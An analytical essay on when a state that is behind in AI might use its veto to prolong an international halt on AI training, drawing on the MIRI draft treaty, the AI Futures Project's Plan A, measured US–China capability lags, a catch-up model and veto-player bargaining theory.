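# Why states behind in AI might prolong an international halt on AI training

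## What an AI training halt is and how it could end

A training halt is an international agreement that stops the training of AI systems above an agreed limit. Its advocates fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and they want more time to learn how. If lifting the halt requires the consent of every member state, a state whose developers are behind may gain from each extra month, and it can withhold its consent to catch up or to obtain technology in return. When would a state have that incentive, how strong would it be, how would the leading state respond, and which rules for restarting training would weaken the incentive?

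No training halt has ever been in force, so the evidence is limited to a few draft agreements, some formal models from 2025 and 2026, and the history of earlier international bans. The draft agreements show what their authors think could work, but they are weak evidence of how governments would behave after signing.

### What a compute cap limits

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its results. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is any later round of adjustment, for instance to make the model better at writing software. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. A halt on training therefore lets people keep using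 the models they have when it begins.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. A compute cap limits the total FLOP used to train one AI system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of a halt built on such a cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would prefer to cap what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they cap computation, which inspectors can count.

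Inspectors can count computing capacity because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make those. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for fabricating the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines required. Large data centres are also conspicuous. Scher and colleagues, who measure computing capacity in H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip, judge that a site with more than 100,000 H100s would be obvious from its size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

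Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell training from inference. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cabling would prevent large training runs while letting a data centre continue to serve customers. Other options in the draft include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. Controls built into the chips could do much of this remotely, but Scher and colleagues estimate that good versions are two to five years away.

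The more chips a developer has, the faster it could reach the cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at an optimistic but realistic rate would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in under three hours. A large site therefore needs continuous monitoring, while hobbyists are very unlikely to break such a cap by accident.

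A cap on training computation leaves much untouched, most importantly research into better training methods. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would after three years permit a system that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The halt would loosen even if no one voted to relax it. Single inventions can also outpace the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold.

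Existing models are a second gap, which has widened since the draft appeared. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up AI research much. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a halt that began now would have to police the use of models as well as their training, and Scher and colleagues expected controls on use to be more invasive.

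### The MIRI draft

The draft has fifteen articles and sorts training runs by size. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and since many of their weights are public, no treaty could recall them. The draft instead limits post-training of models from before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, so that their owners can adjust them but not improve them on a large scale.

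Under these numbers, which Scher and colleagues call guesses that need further study, the leading developers could not lawfully repeat even their own past training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to leave room for better methods, which could raise what a run of that size can produce.

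To enforce the limits, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Companies could still own their chips, and factories could keep making new ones under monitoring, although the states in charge might cap annual output to prevent stockpiling.

To address the problem of better methods, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training methods that would work outside monitored sites and on more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled, while research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Enforcement would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and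 colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. The research restrictions still look much harder to verify than the limits on chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

The agreement has unlimited duration, though a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice under strict conditions. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. Their discussion mentions conditions under which governments might lift it, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. But they call the details "open to debate", and no article of the agreement ends the halt automatically when those conditions are met, so the states with the power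 to end it must decide to do so.

### Whose consent a relaxation would need

Under a consensus rule, any party can block a decision by objecting to it, which gives each party a veto. The effect of a veto depends on the default outcome, meaning what stays in force when a decision fails. If a halt runs until the parties agree to lift it, a veto prolongs it. If a halt runs for five years unless the parties agree to renew it, a veto lets it expire. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a veto on lifting the halt would prolong it.

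Very few states could raise a training threshold, however. The agreement is governed by an Executive Council, which begins with two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, which sits below it and may propose a higher threshold. Article III gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions. It also requires consensus for the Council's own decisions, failing which "the proposed changes are not adopted". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Council must approve a higher threshold or need only refrain from vetoing it. Under either reading, only the United States and China can each block a higher threshold alone.

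| Change | Who starts it | Whose consent it needs | If consent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to the 10^24 threshold | Technical Body | United States and China | The old threshold stays |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General, at once | Nobody's for 30 days, then the United States and China | The old threshold returns |
| Exception for a kind of training, such as medical AI | Technical Body | United States and China, each of which can veto it | The ban applies |
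| One training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government, by reporting it | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing | The run does not start |
| Amendment of the articles | Executive Council | United States and China | The text stays as it is |

The emergency power applies where inaction poses a security risk, which fits tightening the rules far better than relaxing them. It also expires after 30 days unless both Council members approve. A single member can therefore block any lasting change to the threshold, whether up or down. If better training methods were weakening the cap, a state that preferred a weaker cap could keep it that way by refusing to lower the threshold.

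The rule on single runs creates a second veto, over much more routine work. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes, so each of the two governments could slow the other's medium-sized projects, or those of any third country, without changing the thresholds.

Other parties have no vote. They may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. If France or India wanted the halt to last longer, it would have to persuade the United States or China to object on its behalf. The Council's membership could change. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave its eventual membership to negotiation. They expect countries with large economies or armed forces to join the agreement only if the terms suit their interests, and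 a seat on the Council is an obvious term to ask for. Under the current rules, each new Council member would also have a veto.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by a group of American forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a quite different design. The group calls its recommended course Plan A, and when it announced the scenario in July 2026, it stressed that this was a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

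In the scenario, the two governments strike their deal in 2029. They declare their chips to each other, and new training stops everywhere while they negotiate the rules for restarting it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, gives the fullest short account of what follows in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Auditors from each country inspect the other's data centres, which together hold an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek resume training more capable systems, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems as capable as the most gifted humans and set large numbers of these to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure of the results, development starts again and leads to superintelligence. Alexander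 treats that date as a narrative convenience and would wait until 2100 if the work took that long.

Plan A therefore contains two halts, one at the start of the deal and one in the 2030s, with permitted progress between them. Whereas the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would suppress research into better training methods, Plan A would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The leader would give up much of its advantage early on, which should affect how much a laggard can still gain by waiting.

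The two designs differ on duration because their authors fear different failures. Alexander's case for hurrying is partly that arms control agreements tend to break down: the US-Russian START treaties held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A state that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips might also build something dangerous with them in a little over a decade, and cheaper chips and better methods would eventually make dangerous training possible on equipment too small to find. Scher and colleagues accept that their own agreement might fail, but they are more afraid of stopping too briefly, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and they doubt that AI systems would solve it quickly.

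Plan A requires fewer states to agree than a unanimity rule would. The United States and China set the ceiling together, and either can block a change to it. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, these countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

Neither proposal gives every party a veto over ending the halt; both give one to only two governments. Negotiators could also let a majority decide, hand the decision to a technical body, or set a date on which the halt lapses. A veto for every party is still the clearest case to reason from, and its central difficulty remains under both proposals, because one of the two governments with a veto is likely to be behind the other when the halt begins. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company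 was about six months behind the American frontier.

### Where politics stands in late 2026

No training halt exists in early December 2026, but restraint is under discussion. In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", with coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments as the last of three steps. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. On 6 December, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei opposed an American pause unless it was part of a global one that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should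 try", and he considered a looser global slowdown more realistic.

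## Whether a halt closes the gap between leader and laggard

The argument that a laggard is likely to prolong a halt assumes that waiting brings it closer to the leader. Whether a halt would do this depends on which improvements the agreement still allows.

Three quantities describe how far a laggard is behind the leader. The capability gap is the difference between their best AI systems on a common scale, such as a score on a large set of tests. The lead is the number of months since the leader was at the laggard's present level. Catch-up time is the number of months the laggard, if it advances, would need to reach the level where the leader stopped. The gap and the lead usually move together while everyone is training. But if nobody trains for a year, a lead of seven months becomes 19 months by definition, even though both sides' systems and the gap between them are unchanged. The gap and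 the catch-up time are therefore more informative than the lead once a halt has begun.

### A freeze, a common ceiling and a compute cap

Under a freeze, no state may train a system more capable than the best it already has. The capability gap therefore stays the same however long the halt lasts. The laggard has to live with weaker systems throughout, which some laggards would dislike. It may still catch up faster after the freeze if its chips, power supply and engineers improve during it.

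Under a common ceiling, the leader stops where it is and laggards may keep advancing until they reach the same level. The time this takes is the catch-up time. After that, a longer halt cannot bring laggards any closer to the leader in capability, so they no longer have this reason to prolong it.

Plan A contains a ceiling of this kind, and the intention is for others to reach it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in a podcast interview that he wants this because he thinks it terrible for a few companies or one president to control the most capable systems (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But an American government might well see losing its lead as a disadvantage.

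Under a compute cap, algorithms, training data, chips, data centres, energy supply and skills can keep improving unless the agreement adds other rules. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) therefore expects that such a cap would not pause AI, even if it were set below the size of today's usual training runs.

A cap's effect on the lead depends on where it is set. If it is above the laggard's largest training runs but below the leader's, it restrains only the leader, and the laggard gains ground until both are training at the cap. After that, a bigger data centre no longer allows a bigger training run. The remaining lead comes from methods and data, and it may still be substantial. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed to achieve the same result about threefold each year, a seven-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much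 computation. The leader can also use its extra chips to run more experiments, each under the cap, so it may keep finding better methods first.

A low cap would at first act much like a freeze, with the leader keeping its better models. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft is below the runs that produced the best existing systems on both sides, and those systems stay in use. Better training methods would gradually reduce the leader's advantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, took 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit, though it labels the estimate speculative. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would match Grok 4 in five to six years, and a laggard could then build for itself what the leader had long before. The draft restricts research into training methods to prevent this, so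 the laggard's chance of catching up depends heavily on the rules that are hardest to verify.

### How far behind the laggards are

Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. The figure is an average from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months.

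Most of the newer estimates instead compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can reach only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to China's position, but it can mislead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The United States therefore trails China by about three months among open-weight models, even though American companies lead overall with models they keep closed.

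The 93-day lag also depends on when it was measured. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since then. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Lags differ between skills as well. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity, using a version of the index specific to that field (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on this version, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

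Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity evaluations on slightly older Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, but the narrowing AISI found gives the laggard less reason to want a halt, since it is already catching up.

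The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Public scores probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because a developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or by letting its questions slip into the training data.

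All these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best systems longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than the published figures. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead, within a range of about three to ten. In a negotiation, each government could learn about its own companies' unreleased systems but would have to guess at the other side's.

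### How long it takes to reach a stopped leader

A laggard seven months behind would not necessarily need seven months to catch a leader that stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why with a mathematical model. The model assumes that a laggard advances both through its own research and by taking up knowledge the leader has already developed (diffusion).

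In its simplest form the model needs three quantities. G is the capability gap at the moment the leader stops. The letter a stands for the distance the laggard covers each month through its own research, and d for the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The laggard's speed at the start is therefore a + dG. As the gap narrows, a stays the same, but less is left to copy, so the contribution of diffusion shrinks in proportion. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time T, where ln is the natural logarithm:

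T = (1/d) ln(1 + dG/a)

If the laggard was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the lead in months equals G/(a + dG), which is how long the laggard would need to close the gap at its initial speed. If diffusion plays any part, T is longer than that, because the laggard slows down.

Suppose a laggard has stayed 100 units, or six months, behind the leader by advancing 16.7 units a month, with 3.4 coming from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the laggard slows as it catches up because there is less left to copy. After six months it has covered 69 of the 100 units and is advancing by about 7.5 units a month. Its speed falls to little more than 3.4 units a month near the end, and it closes the gap after 12 months, twice the lead.

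However, Gan took the catch-up time of roughly 12 months and the lead of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where both are judgements, and then chose a and d to fit them. The model shows what must hold for the two judgements to be consistent. With a lead of six months, diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of the laggard's progress when the leader stops. The share is 94 per cent with a lead of four months and 58 per cent with a lead of eight. In Gan's main calibration, which also lets AI systems speed up research as they improve, the share is 81 per cent.

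That share looks high for China on a rough check against data. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the computing capacity to double its pace of research. A laggard without any diffusion would then need half the leader's capacity to stay six months behind, while the laggard in the main calibration does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's capacity would support. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent, or a seventh as much, to China. On Gan's assumption, China could therefore do research at about 37 per cent of the American pace, but it would need 71 per cent to stay six months behind without diffusion. Its own research would supply about half of its progress and diffusion the other half. Gan's results for similar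 cases then imply a catch-up time of about eight months. This figure is no firmer than Gan's, because national totals are a crude stand-in for the capacity that leading developers use for research, but it suggests that 12 months may be too long.

The leader could lengthen the catch-up time by making its methods harder to copy, for instance through better security at AI companies, or by slowing the laggard's research, for instance through restrictions on chip sales. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the laggard's research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

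The model also covers a leader that slows down without stopping, as it might under a compute cap. If the leader advances by v units a month, the gap settles at (v − a)/d. In the example above, a leader moving at half its former speed would see its advantage shrink from 100 units to about 37. It would lose the advantage only if it advanced by less than 3.4 units a month, the rate of the laggard's own research. A real cap would probably slow the laggard's research too, which would leave the leader a larger advantage. So a cap that slows everyone is likely to narrow the gap without closing it.

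### Why catch-up time falls while the gap stays fixed

In a freeze, neither side advances, so Gan's capability gap does not change. The time the laggard would need to catch up still falls. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and data centres during the halt, so that computing capacity doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A laggard that began to advance after one year would face the same gap as before but do its own research twice as fast. Diffusion would be no faster, so the catch-up time would fall by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61. After two years of compliance, it would be 5.74 months.

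The fall is proportionally steeper for laggards that rely less on the leader, because their own research makes up more of their progress. Gan calculated several such cases, all with a lead of six months when the freeze begins:

| Laggard | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion (main case) | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
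| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| No diffusion, same computing capacity as the leader | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

The laggard's position therefore improves even though its models do not. If the halt ended in a race, or if the laggard secretly broke the rules, it could close the same gap faster than it could have on the halt's first day. The leader would have less time to notice and respond. Gan uses this shrinking interval in a game of monitoring and breakout. Testing the two countries' models would not show the change, because their scores would stay the same every year.

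Growing capacity also helps the leader. Gan assumes that both countries' research capacity grows at the same rate, so if they restart on the same day, the leader starts from a higher level and still does research faster. Even in one of Gan's simulations where the laggard advances from the first day of a 36-month halt and the leader waits until the end, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, in month 39.6. The laggard overtakes the stopped leader, but then it has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Delay is much more useful to a laggard that wants parity, or the use of a temporary lead, than to one that cares only about finishing first.

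Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and how fast the catch-up time falls depends on the assumed growth in computing capacity. Gan assumes that capacity doubles every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6-fold growth for the most recent year, as of November 2026. At that rate, research capacity would take about 17 months to double instead of 12, and the catch-up time would fall more slowly. But Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, because the same amount of computation now yields more useful work. If AI agents do most of the research, the 4.6-fold figure may be the relevant one. The catch-up time hardly depends on how long AI would advance at full speed. When Gan doubled that period from 18 months to 36, the catch-up time after two years of compliance rose from 5.74 months to 5.80.

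The calculation also leaves out what the laggard could learn during a real freeze. Its researchers could go on studying the leader's methods without using them, and would have a stock of ideas ready when training resumed. In Gan's model, the laggard starts copying only when it starts advancing. Catch-up time could therefore fall faster than the table shows, unless the agreement also restricted research.

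If a limit on chips stopped computing capacity from growing during the halt, the catch-up time in Gan's model would not fall, and a laggard would gain nothing from a longer freeze by this route. The MIRI draft would let the states in charge cap the annual output of chips, which could slow that growth without necessarily stopping it. Plan A, by contrast, lets computing capacity grow enormously.

### Would Plan A strengthen China?

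Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but criticises it on this point. Its paper *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that in the plan's scenario the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On its figures, the United States' share falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 per cent. America's advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one.

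China also catches up in methods because research is public, although an international consortium may forbid the use of algorithms it considers too dangerous. Forethought argues that if the deal broke down and a race began, China would be far more likely to win than it is today. As a safeguard, Plan A would let each government destroy the other's data centres after a violation. The two countries would then rely on chips in storage, in the old ratio of ten to one, but China would still have the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

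In Gan's model, a laggard with at least half the leader's computing capacity can stay six months behind without copying anything. China's capacity is about a seventh of America's today, by Epoch AI's figures, and would be 57 per cent of America's in 2040 under Plan A. China would then no longer depend on American research to keep up.

Part of the shift might happen without any deal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has around 11 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by power consumption, and assumes that this share will reach about 15 per cent by 2031. If that growth continued, a Chinese share of 20 per cent in 2040 would be unsurprising. The scenario's fall in the American share from 80 to 35 per cent is more unusual, and most of what America loses goes to third countries. However, the 15 per cent figure follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project,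 so it is not an independent check on the project's own scenario.

One reply is that China's progress depends so heavily on America's that slowing America would also slow China. Kokotajlo makes this argument in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, where he proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The rough calculation above gives the argument some support. With a seventh of America's computing capacity, China could not stay six months behind through its own research alone, so much of its progress probably comes from elsewhere. Gan's figure of 81 per cent is not further evidence, because it follows from the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

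But the reply answers only part of Forethought's objection. It makes it unlikely that China would race far ahead while America stood still, but it does not show that the balance between them would hold. In the worked example, the laggard slows from 16.7 units a month to little more than 3.4 after the leader stops, as Kokotajlo would predict, yet it still closes the entire gap as it slows. The argument also weakens over time, because it depends on a shortage of Chinese computing capacity that Plan A would largely remove.

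Forethought itself calls the objection "far from decisive", because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. It would still prefer a version that did more to preserve the present balance. To reduce the danger of a very fast race if the deal collapsed, it leans towards a different order, in which a ban on building new chips and chip factories comes first and AI improves slowly through better software. That would also keep computing capacity, the main reason catch-up time falls in Gan's model, roughly where it is. The drawback is that software leaks more easily than hardware. Under such a halt, a laggard's gain from waiting would depend mostly on how much of the leader's software it could copy.

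## How a consensus rule rewards delay

Under a consensus rule, a state that is behind in AI and gains from waiting can use its veto to prolong the halt. How much the other side would have to offer to get its consent depends mainly on what stays in force if they never agree.

### Why the fallback matters

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the basic logic for the budgets of local services such as schools. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget puts one proposal to a referendum. Voters can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to an amount set by law, such as last year's figure or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call this amount the fall-back position, and in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) they call it the reversion point. It corresponds to the default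 outcome of an international agreement.

Suppose the typical voter would like to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection leaves the budget at 60, the voter will accept anything up to 140, because 140 is as far from 100 as 60 is. If rejection leaves no budget, the voter will accept up to 200. If the fallback is 100 or more, the official cannot get a majority for anything larger. Voters have the same preferences in each case, so the fallback alone moves the budget between 100 and 200. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, while admitting it looks perverse, that voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no service.

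The fallback need not reflect anyone's judgement of what is sensible. In Oregon in the 1970s, a school board needed voters' approval for any budget above an amount based on the district's spending in 1916, plus six per cent a year. Districts that had spent little in 1916 still had a low fallback sixty years later, and the model implies that this allowed their boards to get larger budgets approved.

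If a halt lasts until all parties agree to lift it, it continues whenever they fail to agree. A leading state that badly wants to resume training is then like a voter whose schools will close if the vote fails, and it may accept terms it dislikes to avoid that outcome. A state that is behind and content with the halt can demand concessions in return for its consent. The more each additional year of the halt hurts the leader, the larger those concessions can be.

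### What each extra veto does

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, extended this kind of reasoning to any number of parties. He uses "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change, and "winset" for the set of policies that could replace the status quo. If change requires unanimity, the winset contains only policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but cannot enlarge it, because the smaller group would already have accepted any policy that the larger group accepts. Tsebelis mostly writes about the status quo, but he notes that "default solution" is the more general term, since a failure to agree does not always leave things as they were.

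*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones does not affect which changes can pass. If the only question were when to lift a halt, the state that wanted to wait longest would decide. Giving India a veto alongside the United States and China would then matter only if India wanted to wait longer than either of them. Requiring fifty states to agree would still be riskier for the state leading in AI than requiring two, because at least one of the fifty might want a very long halt.

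This changes if the leader pays other states for their consent. Each state would want the payment for itself, so its demands would no longer lie between those of two others, and its previously harmless veto would become another one the leader has to buy out.

Europe provides some evidence that the number of vetoes matters. Until 1987, European governments made most of their joint laws by unanimity. That year, the Single European Act let a qualified majority decide many questions, and Tsebelis credits it with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the governments accepted majority voting partly because they already wanted a single market.

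König and Finke (2007) apply the theory to treaties. It predicts that the EU's Treaty of Nice would stay in force if even one veto player preferred it to the draft constitution, which all 25 governments had signed. The governments of Britain, Denmark and Sweden opposed the reforms and those of Germany and France supported them, but French and Dutch voters rejected the draft in referendums in 2005. The need for national ratification had created veto players other than governments, and it would do the same for a halt if ending the halt required ratification. Much of the draft still took effect in 2009 through the Lisbon Treaty, so the vetoes delayed and altered the reforms but did not prevent them.

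### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how the two sides' interests fit together. Suppose a leader and one laggard must both consent before a halt can end. Each compares one more year of halt with ending it now:

Laggard's payoff to delay = km + s − c

Leader's payoff to delay = −km + s − C

Here m is the number of months of its lead that the leader loses over the year, and k is the value of one month. Because a halt may leave both sides' models unchanged, m is best understood as the fall in the time the laggard would need to catch up. The laggard gains what the leader loses, so km appears with opposite signs. The letter s stands for the safety that another year adds, for instance through alignment research, and both states benefit from it equally. By waiting, each side also forgoes the benefits of more capable AI, such as new medicines. These are c for the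 laggard and C for the leader, and C is larger because the leader would have the better systems sooner.

Let k = 3, m = 4, s = 2, c = 6 and C = 10, in arbitrary points. The four months for m is slightly more than in Gan's main calibration, where the first year of a freeze cuts catch-up time by 3.4 months. Nobody has measured the other quantities. With these values, another year is worth 8 points to the laggard (12 + 2 − 6) and −20 to the leader (−12 + 2 − 10), a combined loss of 12.

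Adding the two payoffs removes km:

(km + s − c) + (−km + s − C) = 2s − (c + C)

When a month of lead passes from one state to the other, one gains what the other loses, so their combined benefit doesn't change. Another year of the halt benefits them jointly only if the safety it brings to both exceeds the benefits they both forgo. With these numbers, their combined net benefit is 2s − 16, so it is in their joint interest to end the halt once another year would add less than 8 points of safety for each state.

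Neither state would choose that moment by itself. The laggard's payoff is 6 + s, which is positive even when the halt no longer makes anyone safer (s = 0). The leader's payoff is s − 22, so the leader wants to resume whenever s is below 22.

| Safety from one more year (s) | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff | Joint payoff | Does either state's wish conflict with the joint interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
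| 0 | 6 | −22 | −16 | The laggard would wait too long |
| 2 (base case) | 8 | −20 | −12 | The laggard would wait too long |
| 8 | 14 | −14 | 0 | The pair is indifferent |
| 15 | 21 | −7 | 14 | The leader would stop too soon |
| 25 | 31 | 3 | 34 | No, both want to wait |

Each state's threshold for ending the halt is skewed toward its own interest. The laggard would end the halt only if s fell below −6, which is 14 points under the joint threshold of 8, and the leader would end it at any s below 22, which is 14 points over. Of those 14 points, 12 come from km. If the halt left the lead intact, so that m was zero, the laggard would want to resume at any s below 6 and the leader at any s below 10, so they would disagree only when s was between 6 and 10. Rules that slow the laggard's catching up, such as limits on new chips, would therefore also make the halt easier to end.

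Under a consensus rule, the halt ends at one state's threshold rather than somewhere between the two. Which threshold applies depends on what happens if the states disagree. If the halt continues until both agree to lift it, it ends when the laggard is ready, which in this example is never. If it lapses unless both agree to renew it, it ends when the leader is ready, at any s below 22.

Which mistake is worse depends on s, the quantity the two states are least likely to agree on. Early in a halt, one more year might cut the risk of a catastrophe so much that s is well above 22. Both states would then want to wait, and the veto would make no difference. Later, as research brings smaller gains, the leader would have a motive to claim that s has fallen, and the laggard would have a motive to deny it. A laggard that sincerely feared AI would vote the same way as one that was buying time, so the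 leader could not easily tell them apart.

The cancellation holds only if a month of lead is worth the same to both states. If it were worth 5 points to the leader and 3 to the laggard, the leader would lose 28 points from another year of the halt, and the joint threshold would rise from 8 to 12. A narrower lead might also harm both states if evenly matched rivals would race harder once the halt ended, or help both if the laggard felt less threatened. The example also leaves out third countries, which would share the safety and forgo some benefits, so counting them could move the joint threshold in either direction.

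### Who has to pay

With the base numbers, the leader would give the laggard as many as 20 points to end the halt now, and the laggard would accept anything above 8. Any transfer between 8 and 20 points leaves both better off than another year of halt would. The 12-point difference equals what the two would jointly lose by waiting that year.

Suppose instead that the halt lapses unless both states renew it. The laggard would pay at most 8 for another year and the leader would want at least 20 to agree, so they make no deal and the halt ends without the leader paying anything. Under the other default, where the halt continues unless both agree to end it, the leader has to pay the laggard to end it.

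When s is 15, the halt ought to continue, and any payment now goes from the laggard to the leader. If the halt lapses by default, the laggard has to pay between 7 and 21 points to renew it. If it continues by default, the laggard pays nothing, because the leader would offer at most 7 points to end the halt and the laggard would refuse anything under 21.

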